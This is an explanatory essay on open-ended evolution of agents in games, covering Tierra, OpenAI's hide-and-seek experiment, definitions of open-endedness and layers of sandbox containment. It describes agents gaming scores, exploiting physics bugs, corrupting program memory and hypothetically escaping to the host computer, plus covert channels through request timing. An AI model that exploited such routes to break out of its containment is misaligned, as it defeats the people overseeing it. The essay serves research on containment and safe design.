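# Open-ended evolution of agents in games: can innovation be allowed without breaking the sandbox?

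## Games, populations of agents, and the layers of a sandbox

Open-ended evolution is the study of populations that copy, vary and compete without a final target and keep producing something new. The usual model is life on Earth, and since about 1990 researchers have tried to reproduce its continuing novelty in computer programs. Many work with games, because a game supplies a small world with its own rules. The game runs inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. Researchers hope the agents will surprise them, but the game's designers could guard only against behaviour they foresaw. Whether invention can continue within the limits they set depends on how the agents learn, what counts as invention, and which limits are in question.

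### Agents, reward and selection

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. At any moment the environment is in some state. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent improves its policy through trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An agent that always repeats its best-known action will never find a better one, so a common method is to pick a random action one time in ten. Much of the new behaviour in reinforcement learning starts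 with random actions like these.

Evolution works on a population instead of a single learner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that it can happen in any medium where replication, variation and selection come together. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation means randomly changing some of its elements. For selection, the researcher usually writes a fitness function, a measure that determines which agents reproduce. To evolve a walking robot, one might measure how far each controller carries the robot before it falls, and breed from the controllers that get farthest. Like the reward for a single learner, the fitness function expresses what the designer wants as a number.

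Some experiments have no fitness function. In Tierra, self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that manage to copy themselves remain. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, calls this kind of selection intrinsic, because the world itself carries it out, and calls a hand-written fitness function extrinsic. He argues that intrinsic selection can itself evolve, while extrinsic selection changes only in ways its programmer provided for. But without a written fitness function, designers who want control have no measure to correct when the results are unwelcome.

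Taylor also explains why a population of interacting agents matters. Individuals that do not affect one another and are judged by a fixed measure improve only until no available change makes them better. Once they interact, each agent's progress changes the problem the others face, as happened between the two teams in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game.

### Why researchers use games

Games are cheap to run, repeatable and closed. A simulator can run faster than real time, return to exactly the same starting state and let the experimenter see everything in it, advantages that *OpenApps* (2025) lists for simulated environments in general. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that agents can explore safely in simulation when the side effects would be unacceptable elsewhere. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes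 using simulated sandboxes to test whether advanced AI has acceptable values.

A closed world can still be large. The running example here will be an invented foraging game, in which four agents move about a grid of 10 by 10 cells where berries grow at random. On each turn an agent steps to a neighbouring cell, picks up a berry or puts one down. Each cell either has a berry or does not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of berries, and the four agents can stand in 100⁴ combinations of cells. Together these give about 10³⁸ states. A computer that visited a billion states every second would need a few hundred billion times the present age of the universe to see them all. Real games are larger still. Plaat gives estimates of 10⁴⁷ states for chess, 10¹⁷⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁸⁵ for the strategy game StarCraft.

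Numbers like these are why Taylor counts a search through a fixed, finite space as a kind of open-endedness. Such a search must end in theory, but it may take longer than anyone could live. Other design choices can close a system much sooner. *Open-Ended Evolution* (2022), an entry in an online encyclopedia of artificial life, gives the example of agents whose genomes are strings of five binary digits, so that only 32 genomes exist. But a large number of states does not guarantee interesting behaviour. In *Endless Frontiers?*, the abstract of a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the speaker complains that arcade-like games have tightly defined tasks and mostly static worlds, and that the features that make a game a good benchmark also produce brittle policies.

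### What counts as open-ended

There is no full agreement on a definition. The one this subject now leans on most comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be policies, pictures, scientific papers or anything else, and an observer who tries to predict them. A loss measures how far each prediction misses. Write L(t, T) for the expected loss when an observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the artefact that appears at the later time T. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

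- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for all times t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Novelty requires that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at time t, the artefact at any later time T is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict, though many easier ones may come in between. Learnability requires that, of two observers facing the same artefact, the one with the longer history predicts it better. In the foraging game, let the artefacts be recordings of each generation's play. Someone who stopped watching at generation 100, when all agents simply roamed, should find later generations increasingly hard to predict, and should predict generation 500 less well than someone who watched until generation 400.

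Random noise changes constantly but fails the test. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows only static. Suppose a pixel takes one of four colours with equal probability. Once an observer has learned this, the expected loss is two bits for every later frame, which is the information needed to name one colour out of four. The static fails the novelty requirement because later frames are never harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the sequence fails the learnability requirement because knowing the old channels doesn't help predict the next one.

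Evolution experiments also produce noise, since most mutants are accidents that soon vanish. *Open-Ended Evolution* describes two ways to filter it out. One counts only organisms that still have descendants after a set number of generations. The other pairs each experiment with a "shadow" run in which adaptation plays no part, and subtracts the shadow run's novelty from the experiment's.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues point out that an oracle that already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in the policies of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. An average player would find them new but would at some point stop learning from them. For an expert, who falls between the two, such a system can be open-ended. It also depends on how long they observe it. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of task variants in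 a simulated 3D world, stopped showing much that was new after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of a month.

Whether a fixed game meets the novelty condition may depend on the time horizon. If the game involves no chance and can produce only finitely many different artefacts, and the observer at time t keeps to a single prediction, then the loss can take only finitely many values, so it cannot keep rising forever. The game therefore fails the condition on an infinite horizon, though it might still pass over the lifetime of any actual experiment.

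Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition for their analysis of safety and make the frozen observer explicit in their notation. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. For example, foraging agents might perform increasingly elaborate dances, each surprising but understandable given the previous one, without gathering any more berries.

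Zhu and Van Roy therefore measure the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing, on average, in proportion to time. They apply this definition to bandits, problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. A bandit with eight actions is never open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify the best action. Their definition suits an engineer's interest in capability. From here on, "open-ended" is used as Hughes and colleagues define it, which better suits a question about invention, because an invention can be new even if it is useless or unwelcome.

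### Four layers of constraint

An exploit is a behaviour that succeeds because the system permits something the designer did not intend. Lehman and colleagues sorted 32 anecdotes from researchers into four groups, two of which concern exploits. In one group, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the other, evolved solutions exploited faults in software or hardware. A finer division is useful for containment, because a trick that spoils an experiment calls for different precautions from one that deletes files. An agent may break the score, the intended rules, the program that runs the game, or the computer that hosts it.

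**The score.** Suppose the foraging game awards a point for each berry an agent picks up, because the designer wants agents that search the grid well. One agent picks up and puts down the same berry for two hundred turns and earns a hundred points. Every move is legal and the program works correctly, but the score no longer measures how well the agent searches.

**The intended rules.** Suppose the designer wants an agent to starve after twenty turns without food, but the code reduces an agent's energy only when it moves. An agent that stands still then never starves. The program is again running exactly as written, but its rule differs from the one the designer intended, and selection will favour agents that exploit the difference.

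**The game program.** The grid's columns are numbered 0 to 9, and the programmer forgot to check for the edge. An agent steps off the eastern side and puts a berry down in column 10, which does not exist. The program writes the berry into the next stretch of memory, which holds the scores, and the agent's total jumps. At this layer the game is no longer running as a game, because the agent has changed the program's records by a route that neither the written nor the intended rules include.

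**The host computer.** By putting down berries in the right order, an agent fills that memory with instructions that the computer then runs. These instructions might delete files or open a network connection. An agent that starts from random behaviour is very unlikely to find such a sequence. A language-model agent may already have information about faults of this type, because its model was trained on large amounts of human text.

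In computer security, a sandbox protects the host. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a controlled environment that restricts a program to the resources it has permission to use and usually blocks it from the file system or the network. Such a sandbox could stop the berry-written instructions from deleting anything, but it wouldn't stop the agent from picking up the same berry a hundred times.

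The boundaries between the layers are not always sharp, and designers may disagree about whether the missing hunger rule is a bad rule or a bug. A practical test is whether the repair would change the scoring formula, the rules as coded, the program's handling of its own memory, or the machine's permissions.

### Containment and isolation

Containment limits what agents can affect outside their world, while isolation limits what information reaches them from outside. The two are easy to confuse because a program without a network connection can neither send nor receive data, and so has both. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, can provide one without the other. In its simplest form, it is an optical fibre with the transmitter removed at one end. A military network can take in public data through a data diode without leaking anything, so it has containment without isolation.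 A dam can use one to publish its outflow figures without giving attackers a way to reach the floodgates, which is isolation without containment.

In the foraging game, too, a researcher who loads a new map every night, based on photographs of real orchards, weakens isolation but not containment. Posting the agents' moves on a public website and letting nothing back in weakens containment but not isolation. Ordinary software seldom separates the inward and outward flows this clearly. Even "read-only" access to the internet weakens containment, because a program must send a request to read a web page, and the request can carry information out. A bare acknowledgement of receipt can also carry a message if the sender varies its timing.

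*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on societies of language-model agents, defines isolation formally. A system is isolated if, given the present state of all its agents, their next state does not depend on an outside standard of safe behaviour. The condition covers only the flow of information into the system. Agents can begin with a vast stock of human knowledge and still count as isolated, provided they receive no new information about the standard later. By the same reasoning, a designer who watches for unsafe behaviour and corrects the fitness function each time ends the isolation, although the agents are as well contained as before.

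Much disagreement on this subject arises because some people are discussing what enters the sandbox and others what leaves it. Taylor suggests that a computational system might enlarge its space of possibilities by drawing on internet resources, for example through trading agents that discover new sources of data. That is an argument against isolation, but the same game could still need containment to keep an agent from reaching the file system.

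### The question by layer

The question of the whole subject can now take a more exact form: which innovations does each layer permit, and which does it exclude?

| Layer | Innovation it permits | Innovation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Any behaviour at all, though only high-scoring behaviour spreads | Nothing outright; low-scoring behaviour dies out, including first steps that might have led somewhere |
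| Intended rules | Whatever the designer would accept on seeing it | Tricks the designer would reject, but only if someone notices them and changes the code |
| Game program | Everything the code can represent, intended or not | Anything the code cannot represent, such as a boat in a game without water |
| Host computer | Any computation within the program's memory, time and permissions | Effects on files, networks and other programs beyond those permissions |

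Taylor's three grades of novelty show why permitted innovations are hard to separate from excluded ones. A new route between bushes is exploratory, since it fits the observer's existing description of the game. The first agent to guard a bush while all the others roam is expansive, because the description needs a new entry but no new concept. If agents began to trade, leaving berries for one another in exchange for safe passage, the observer would need a new concept, and Taylor would call the novelty transformational. But the agent that drops a berry into the table of scores also requires a new concept, because no description of foraging includes computer memory. The definition by Hughes and colleagues does not separate the two cases either. Trade and memory corruption can both baffle an observer who stopped watching early and make sense to one who kept watching. The designer's intention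 separates them, but neither definition includes it. A designer who blocks the unwanted kind of novelty has to hope that enough of the wanted kind remains for the population to keep inventing.

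## The view that a fixed game world can keep producing innovations

Some researchers hold that a game can keep producing innovations without its designer adding to it. They argue that a few simple rules are enough if several agents learn or evolve side by side, because whatever one agent achieves becomes a new problem for the others. If they are right, a designer could build a sandbox once, check it thoroughly and keep it closed while the agents inside kept inventing.

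### How agents set problems for one another

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts from a game of Go with only one player, who places black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. Placing stones all along the edge does this perfectly, and a learner who has discovered that has nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes real Go, which has kept people busy for thousands of years even though the board is the same size.

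In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a learner can work up from easy ones to hard ones. Leibo and colleagues call a series that the learners produce themselves an autocurriculum. Each step is a "challenge", meaning a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. In the foraging game, suppose one agent learns to guard the cells where berries are thickest. Roaming, which used to work well for the other three, now works badly. One of them may discover that dropping a berry a few cells away draws the guard off, and from then on a guard does better if it ignores bait. The agents have had to solve two new problems under the same rules.

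An agent can explore by picking a random move one time in ten, but it gives up some reward by doing so. In an autocurriculum, an agent can always take the action it currently rates best and still arrive at new behaviour, because the other agents keep changing which action is best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It can free an agent from a local optimum, a behaviour that only a large change could improve. Once opponents learn to beat that behaviour, small changes may improve the agent's results again.

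Cooperation can drive the process too. If berries grew back only next to other berries, every forager would gain from general restraint, but each would gain more by picking while the others held back. A group can deal with this by punishing greedy pickers, and Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which some agents learned to do so. But punishing takes time away from foraging, so every agent would rather leave it to someone else, which creates a second dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such dilemmas may keep following one another and grow in scope.

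Leibo and colleagues' best evidence came from board games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions. It rediscovered several patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations. The chess openings AlphaZero played most often also changed during training. Leibo and colleagues conclude that self-play does seem able to keep generating novelties when the space of strategies is huge, even if finite.

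Proponents of this view do not claim that a fixed game will always keep producing innovations. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, once a population has moved from rock to paper to scissors, rock becomes the winning choice again, and the population can repeat this cycle forever without making lasting progress. The same cycling can start in a more complex game if an agent forgets how it beat its early opponents, so successful programs usually train against many varied old versions of themselves as well as the latest one.

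In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) restate the optimistic view that an autocurriculum can, in theory, let innovation grow without bound, limited only by the environment's space of strategies and the agents' capacity to learn. A fixed game has a fixed space of strategies, so the view depends on that space being so large that the agents never come close to exhausting it. Their experiments use simple network games, in which agents cooperated more readily with opponents that shared more of their artificial genes. The arms race they expect in richer worlds is still a hypothesis.

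### Tierra

The same mechanism operates without any reward in Tierra, the world of self-copying programs. The biologist Thomas Ray, who built it, wanted organisms that could evolve structures he had not designed. Ray (1991) argues in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that selection by a hand-written fitness function can never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

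Tierra's world is a block of memory, which Ray calls the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program, or creature, occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own processor, simulated in software. The processors' language has 32 instructions. A routine called the slicer gives each creature a short turn to run. When the soup is about 80% full, another routine, the reaper, begins to remove creatures. Older ones generally go first, but a creature whose instructions cause errors moves up the queue.

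Variation comes from random faults. The system flips one bit somewhere in the soup for roughly every 10,000 instructions the creatures execute, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy. It also makes instructions misfire occasionally, so a command to add one may add two or zero.

Ray began each run with a single creature of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could do nothing except reproduce:

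1. It searches the memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It asks for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which writes the creature into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The daughter gets a processor of its own, and the parent returns to step 2.

After about 400,000 instructions some 375 creatures fill the soup, and competition begins.

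Two features of this world made parasites possible. First, a creature finds a piece of code by looking for the nearest matching pattern, which may lie in a neighbour. Second, a creature can read and run other creatures' code, though it can write only in its own memory. Ray traces one parasite to a single flipped bit, which turned the pattern marking the copying routine into the pattern marking the creature's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its daughter had no copying routine, so it could reproduce only by finding and running the routine of an ordinary creature close enough in memory. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

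Some hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame it. Hyperparasites went beyond resistance and took over the parasites' processors. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the parasite's processor with the hyperparasite's position and length, so the processor made copies of the hyperparasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Among these, creatures of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between them and captured control as it passed.

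The physical world offered only processor time and memory throughout. Ray reasons that such a world, on its own, should favour creatures that copy themselves with less processor time. That happened, but much of the evolution consisted of creatures finding ways to use one another. Ray also tested how a parasite affects diversity. With mutation switched off, he let 20 size classes of host compete, and only the eight smallest survived. When he added one type of parasite and ran the contest somewhat longer, 16 classes remained, counting the parasite. So interaction can preserve variety that competition alone would remove, although this experiment did not test how long new forms keep appearing.

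The longest runs of Tierra provide mixed evidence that a fixed world can keep producing innovations. Creatures around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, creatures 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray saw further upheavals within that range but no lasting move beyond it, and two populations died out when their genomes became too long for the mutation rate. Researchers who later tried to measure continuing innovation in systems like Tierra got discouraging results.

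### Ray's virtual computer as a container

Ray gives three reasons for running his creatures on a computer he invented instead of a real one. He calls the danger of escape the most urgent, because machine code that evolved freely might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate, since their code would keep changing. The second reason is that creatures written for one make of processor would become obsolete with it. The third is that almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not work. A language designed for evolution can tolerate far more of these changes.

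The first and third reasons together help the case of those who favor a fixed world. In Tierra, the software layer that contained the creatures also made it easier for them to evolve, so containment did not require giving up innovation.

Ray argued that a creature's instructions can run only inside the Tierra program. The real machine treats them as data, like the text in a word processor's file. Ray (1996) even wrote that the virtual system "provides absolute security". In terms of the four layers, he had put an interpreter between the game program and the host computer. The creatures had no instruction for opening a file, so no sequence of instructions could open one unless the interpreter had a fault. The foraging agent that put a berry in column 10 also had only legal moves, but a missing check let it write where it should not.

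In 1995 Ray proposed spreading Tierra over many computers on the internet. In the proposal's *Containment* section, he explains that creatures would move between machines only through Tierra's own software, which does not evolve. He compares this to email, arguing that the people who send it can't be controlled and are sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm on the network because they are only data. The comparison was too optimistic even then, since the Morris worm of 1988 had spread partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program.

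Ray also planned hard limits on how much each creature could send, and Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project. If traffic still grew too heavy, Ray intended to penalize creatures for using the network, so that they could still use it but would evolve to use it less.

### Hide-and-seek

The fullest record of an autocurriculum in a simulated physical world comes from OpenAI. The company's earlier *Competitive self-play* reported that simulated robots in simple contests, such as sumo wrestling, discovered tackling, ducking and faking, although nobody had designed the contests with these skills in mind. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) then gave agents objects to use in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

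The hide-and-seek game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects in front of them and lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders receive +1 when no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The only other term in the score is a penalty of 10 for an agent that goes too far outside a square 18 metres across.

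The agents do not reproduce. They share one neural network, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts after each batch of play. "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine in *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, though he saw analogous patterns. The experiment is therefore relevant to the autocurriculum, but it relates to open-ended evolution only by analogy.

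Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages. The game counts below are theirs except for the last, which Quanta Magazine gives.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| 2. Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
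| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

The researchers had expected the run to end with the fourth stage, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They brought a box to it, climbed up and stepped across onto the box. An agent in this simulator moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't standing on the ground, so if it grabs the box beneath its feet while moving, the box moves with it.

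### What the six stages depended on

The rules were simple, but the training was large-scale. Baker and colleagues used batches of 64,000 short stretches of play for each adjustment of the network, and a standard run took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. With batches of 32,000 the agents needed only slightly more games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached ramp defence. The result also depended on a second network, which estimated during training how well a game was going and normally had information about the whole arena. When the researchers limited it to what the agents could see, the agents got no further than ramp use with the same amount of computation.

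Varying the arenas mattered at least as much. All six stages still appeared with one hider against one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as walls and starting positions changed from game to game. Without walls, full teams reached four stages and single opponents only two. In the simplest of these worlds, hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields. The successful runs kept the rules and the procedure for generating arenas fixed, while the arenas themselves varied. A single unchanging arena would have been much worse for producing inventions, so the claim that a fixed world suffices should be qualified to allow for this variation.

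### Running off with the box

In announcing the results, OpenAI warned that agents quite often find a way to exploit an environment or its physics engine that the builders did not intend. Packt Hub, a technology news site, relayed the company's four examples:

- Seekers surf on boxes.
- Hiders, in rare cases, take a box and run away with it endlessly, if no penalty keeps them in the play area.
- Hiders abuse the simulation of contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area.
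- Seekers run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward.

None of these four behaviors reached the game program's memory or the host computer. The hider that runs off with a box exploits a flaw in the scoring, because it earns points for hiding in a way the designers did not want. The other three work because the simulated physics differs from what the designers had in mind, and fixing them would require changing the coded rules.

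The penalty of 10 discourages the endless running, much like Ray's charge for network use. An agent can still leave the square, but it no longer benefits from leaving. Agents still invented an unexpected strategy under such a penalty in a variant of the game where seekers collect food and hiders protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to wall in the food, but the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes.

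The researchers ran this variant with three settings of a penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer wall. With no penalty, the trap appeared after about 35 billion samples of play, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. With a penalty that applied only after the preparation phase, the trap took 70 billion samples to appear. With a penalty throughout the game, it took 140 billion, four times as many as with no penalty, and the hiders found another use for a long box, keeping to the middle of the room and pushing the seekers away with it.

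### Was box surfing an innovation or a breach?

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth of the six stages that make up their main result. In their closing discussion, they also list it among the exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", which they would like future environments to avoid.

The trick can reasonably be called an innovation. No rule forbade climbing on boxes, the trick took several coordinated steps, and it solved a problem the hiders had created. The hiders could also learn to counter it, which they could hardly have done if the seekers had simply overwritten the score. Baker said the team had not expected it and found it exciting.

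The case for calling box surfing an exploit is that it breaches the game's intended rules. A person standing on a crate cannot slide it across a floor by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the push of the feet cancel out. The designers chose a physics simulator because they wanted behaviour grounded in a physical world, and the agents took advantage of a place where the simulator departed from real physics.

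Both descriptions are true, since a behaviour can be new and unintended at once. This makes it hard to remove the exploits while keeping the inventions. If agents could propel themselves only while standing on the ground, box surfing would be impossible and the hiders would have no need to defend against it, so two of the six stages would disappear. Other strategies might have replaced them, but the researchers had foreseen none and had thought the run complete after four stages.

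Tierra's parasites did not raise this difficulty, although they too relied on something the system permitted, which was running a neighbour's code. Ray had no particular behaviour in mind for his creatures beyond copying themselves, and he hoped for surprises, so the parasites broke no intended rule. The more closely a designer specifies how a game should be played, the more of the agents' inventions will count as breaches.

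### Six stages and the hope of unbounded skills

Baker and colleagues hope that autocurricula in physically grounded, open-ended environments could eventually let agents acquire an unbounded number of skills that matter to humans. But at the end of the paper they concede that the space of strategies in their own game is "inherently bounded", and that the agents will probably not get past the six stages unless someone extends the environment.

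The only objects agents can move are boxes and ramps. In the sixth stage, the hiders lock all of them, and the seekers cannot unlock what the hiders have locked. If the hiders have enough time to lock everything, the seekers have no movable objects left to use in a counter-strategy.

Small teams of hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the researchers think this is why the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence. The hiders therefore still had reason to find a better strategy, but no seventh strategy appeared. Competition can give agents a reason to innovate, but the game world must also contain a new strategy within their reach.

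By Hughes and colleagues' definition, hide-and-seek looks open-ended only for a limited time. An observer who stopped watching when the agents were building forts would not have predicted the use of ramps, still less box surfing, and one who watched for longer would have understood each step better. After the surf defence, little would have surprised either observer. The innovations do not seem to have come faster over time either, since the agents needed 10 million games to get from ramp use to ramp defence and then 270 million more to reach box surfing.

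The hope for unbounded innovation concerned richer worlds than this one, so six stages in a small arena cannot refute it. They do support the more modest claim that competition under simple rules can take agents well past what the designers foresaw. The claim that innovation is unbounded also requires assuming that the supply of usable strategies grows faster than agents use it up. Baker and colleagues called their simulator "very extensible", which is a reason to expect more stages if people keep extending it, but not if they leave it unchanged.

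### Self-play in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use competition to produce unscripted behaviour. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses self-play to discover the basic movements of a simulated body. Humanoids in an earlier boxing and fencing system instead learned their basic movements from reference motions before they competed.

Recent work also describes where plain self-play fails. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade one another, lists three known problems: cycling strategies, forgetting, and the collapse of one side. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points to a limit that remains even when training goes well. Self-play looks for the most robust solution rather than all the ways to beat an opponent. This matters for continuing innovation because a population that settles on one excellent strategy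 has stopped producing new ones.

Several groups now use language models to get past these limits. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have a model write each player's strategy as a computer program. They tested this on Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns poorly chases a slower evader that can turn at will. They give the model existing programs and their scores against each other, and it writes a new one. The most successful version keeps an archive of programs. It adds any new program unlike those already there, and replaces an existing program with a similar one only if the new one plays better. The model wrote 250 programs for each side, ranging from simple rules of thumb to methods that search ahead through possible moves. The best matched or beat the human-written strategies used for comparison.

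This looks like the variety that ordinary self-play lacks, but competition may not have produced all of it. In a control experiment, Dharna and colleagues asked the model for new programs without showing it any results from the game. The model explored less widely, yet its best pursuers were still better than some of the human-written ones. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned about the field from textbooks and published code. If so, much of the invention in Car Tag came from outside the game, and competition mainly widened the search and selected from what it found.

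Writing strategies as code also affects containment. A hide-and-seek agent could only move, grab and lock, but a strategy written in a general programming language can in principle attempt anything the host allows. Dharna and colleagues therefore run every strategy inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* describes Digital Red Queen, a system that resembles Tierra with a language model added. Small assembly programs compete to survive in the memory of a virtual machine, and each new champion must face all the earlier ones. Random changes ruin ordinary code, so Ray had to design a language for Tierra that tolerated them. A language model eases the same problem because it can propose changes that make sense.

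*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) trains agents on combat tasks from StarCraft. It uses a model that can interpret video to guide the sequence of tasks based on recordings of play, so the agents no longer set all the problems for one another. This worked better than choosing tasks by the agents' learning signal alone, which can miss a policy that is close to a successful strategy but not yet winning.

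*AgentGarten* (October 2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents that see the arena from a first-person view and start with empty playbooks, with no tactics recorded from earlier games. Over several rounds of five games each, they developed tool use and counter-strategies like those of 2019, when the first forts took 25 million games and the first ramps 100 million. The 2019 agents, however, began with random networks and had to learn even how objects move. An agent built on a model trained on human text and images may have encountered forts and ramps before its first game, perhaps in accounts of OpenAI's experiment. Reaching the old milestones in so few games is a large gain in efficiency, but a seventh stage would be better evidence that the game can still produce something new.

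## The view that a population cut off from outside information loses novelty and safety

Other researchers argue that agents in a closed game, learning only from one another, will stop producing anything new and will lose whatever grasp of human values they started with. Both claims are about the information that reaches the population. Even if they are correct, the population might still need strict limits on what it can send out.

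### A finite world must repeat itself

The simplest argument applies to any kind of agent. If a closed game has N possible states, and each state leads to exactly one next state, the game must return to an earlier state within N steps. It then repeats the same cycle forever, because each state always leads to the same successor. Dice rolls inside the program don't prevent this, because a computer without outside input produces its "random" numbers by formula, and the formula's current value is part of the state.

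The argument is sound but nearly irrelevant in practice, because a repeat can take so long. A memory of 1,000 bits, slightly less than one text message, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹ states. A machine taking a billion billion steps every second since the beginning of the universe would have taken only about 4 × 10³⁵. The first repeat can come well before the machine has visited every state. If each state's successor were picked at random, the first repeat would typically come after about the square root of the number of states, which is still around 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

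The proof also gives only an upper limit. A game might fall into a short cycle within minutes, as a population playing rock-paper-scissors can, or it might pass through more states than anyone could watch, all of them dull. It is more useful to ask whether future states contain information an observer could learn from.

A closed computation, such as a deterministic game, can give an observer with limited computing power a great deal to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains why this is so even though, in one strict sense, the game never produces any information, since anyone who knew its rules and starting state could work out the rest. Perfect chess can be described briefly as following every line of play to its end and choosing the best, but nobody can carry that out. AlphaZero's networks play well with a feasible amount of computation, using tens of millions of parameters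 that hold structure no one could have seen by reading the rules. The case against isolation therefore has to rest on information that the rules do not contain even implicitly.

### Humans and AI building on each other's knowledge

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness as requiring novelty and learnability, and they accept that closed self-play can meet this definition. Their example is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Professionals found its moves improbable and improved by studying them, but still lost to later versions. Hughes and colleagues consider such results narrow, because self-play in Go cannot by itself discover a technology that combines ideas from distant fields. The rules keep the search small enough to succeed, and people can understand what it finds largely because people invented the game.

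Language models have the opposite weakness. They cover many subjects, but a model trained on a fixed dataset has nothing new for an observer who has already learned the patterns in that data. Hughes and colleagues doubt that any dataset gathered in advance could teach a model to keep making discoveries, because each discovery depends on what has come before and on what the observer now expects. Their template is science, in which people propose an idea, test it against evidence, record the result and build on it.

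They therefore describe a joint system in which AI systems build on one another's results, humans do the same, and each side learns from the other. The whole process produces knowledge that neither side had. In the foraging game, the agents might discover that a half-picked patch recovers faster than a bare one. A researcher watching the recordings could then work out why and add a second plant that grows only in the shade of the first, giving the agents something new to discover. The researcher may also notice that three agents have been starving the fourth.

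On this account, safety and open-endedness both require that people can follow the agents' behaviour. If it becomes too complex, the system is no longer learnable for human observers, and they can no longer supervise it. The system's products might remain novel and learnable to the system itself, if its memory is better than ours, after people can no longer follow them, which is why Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority. People also need to direct the system, since one that explores all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems.

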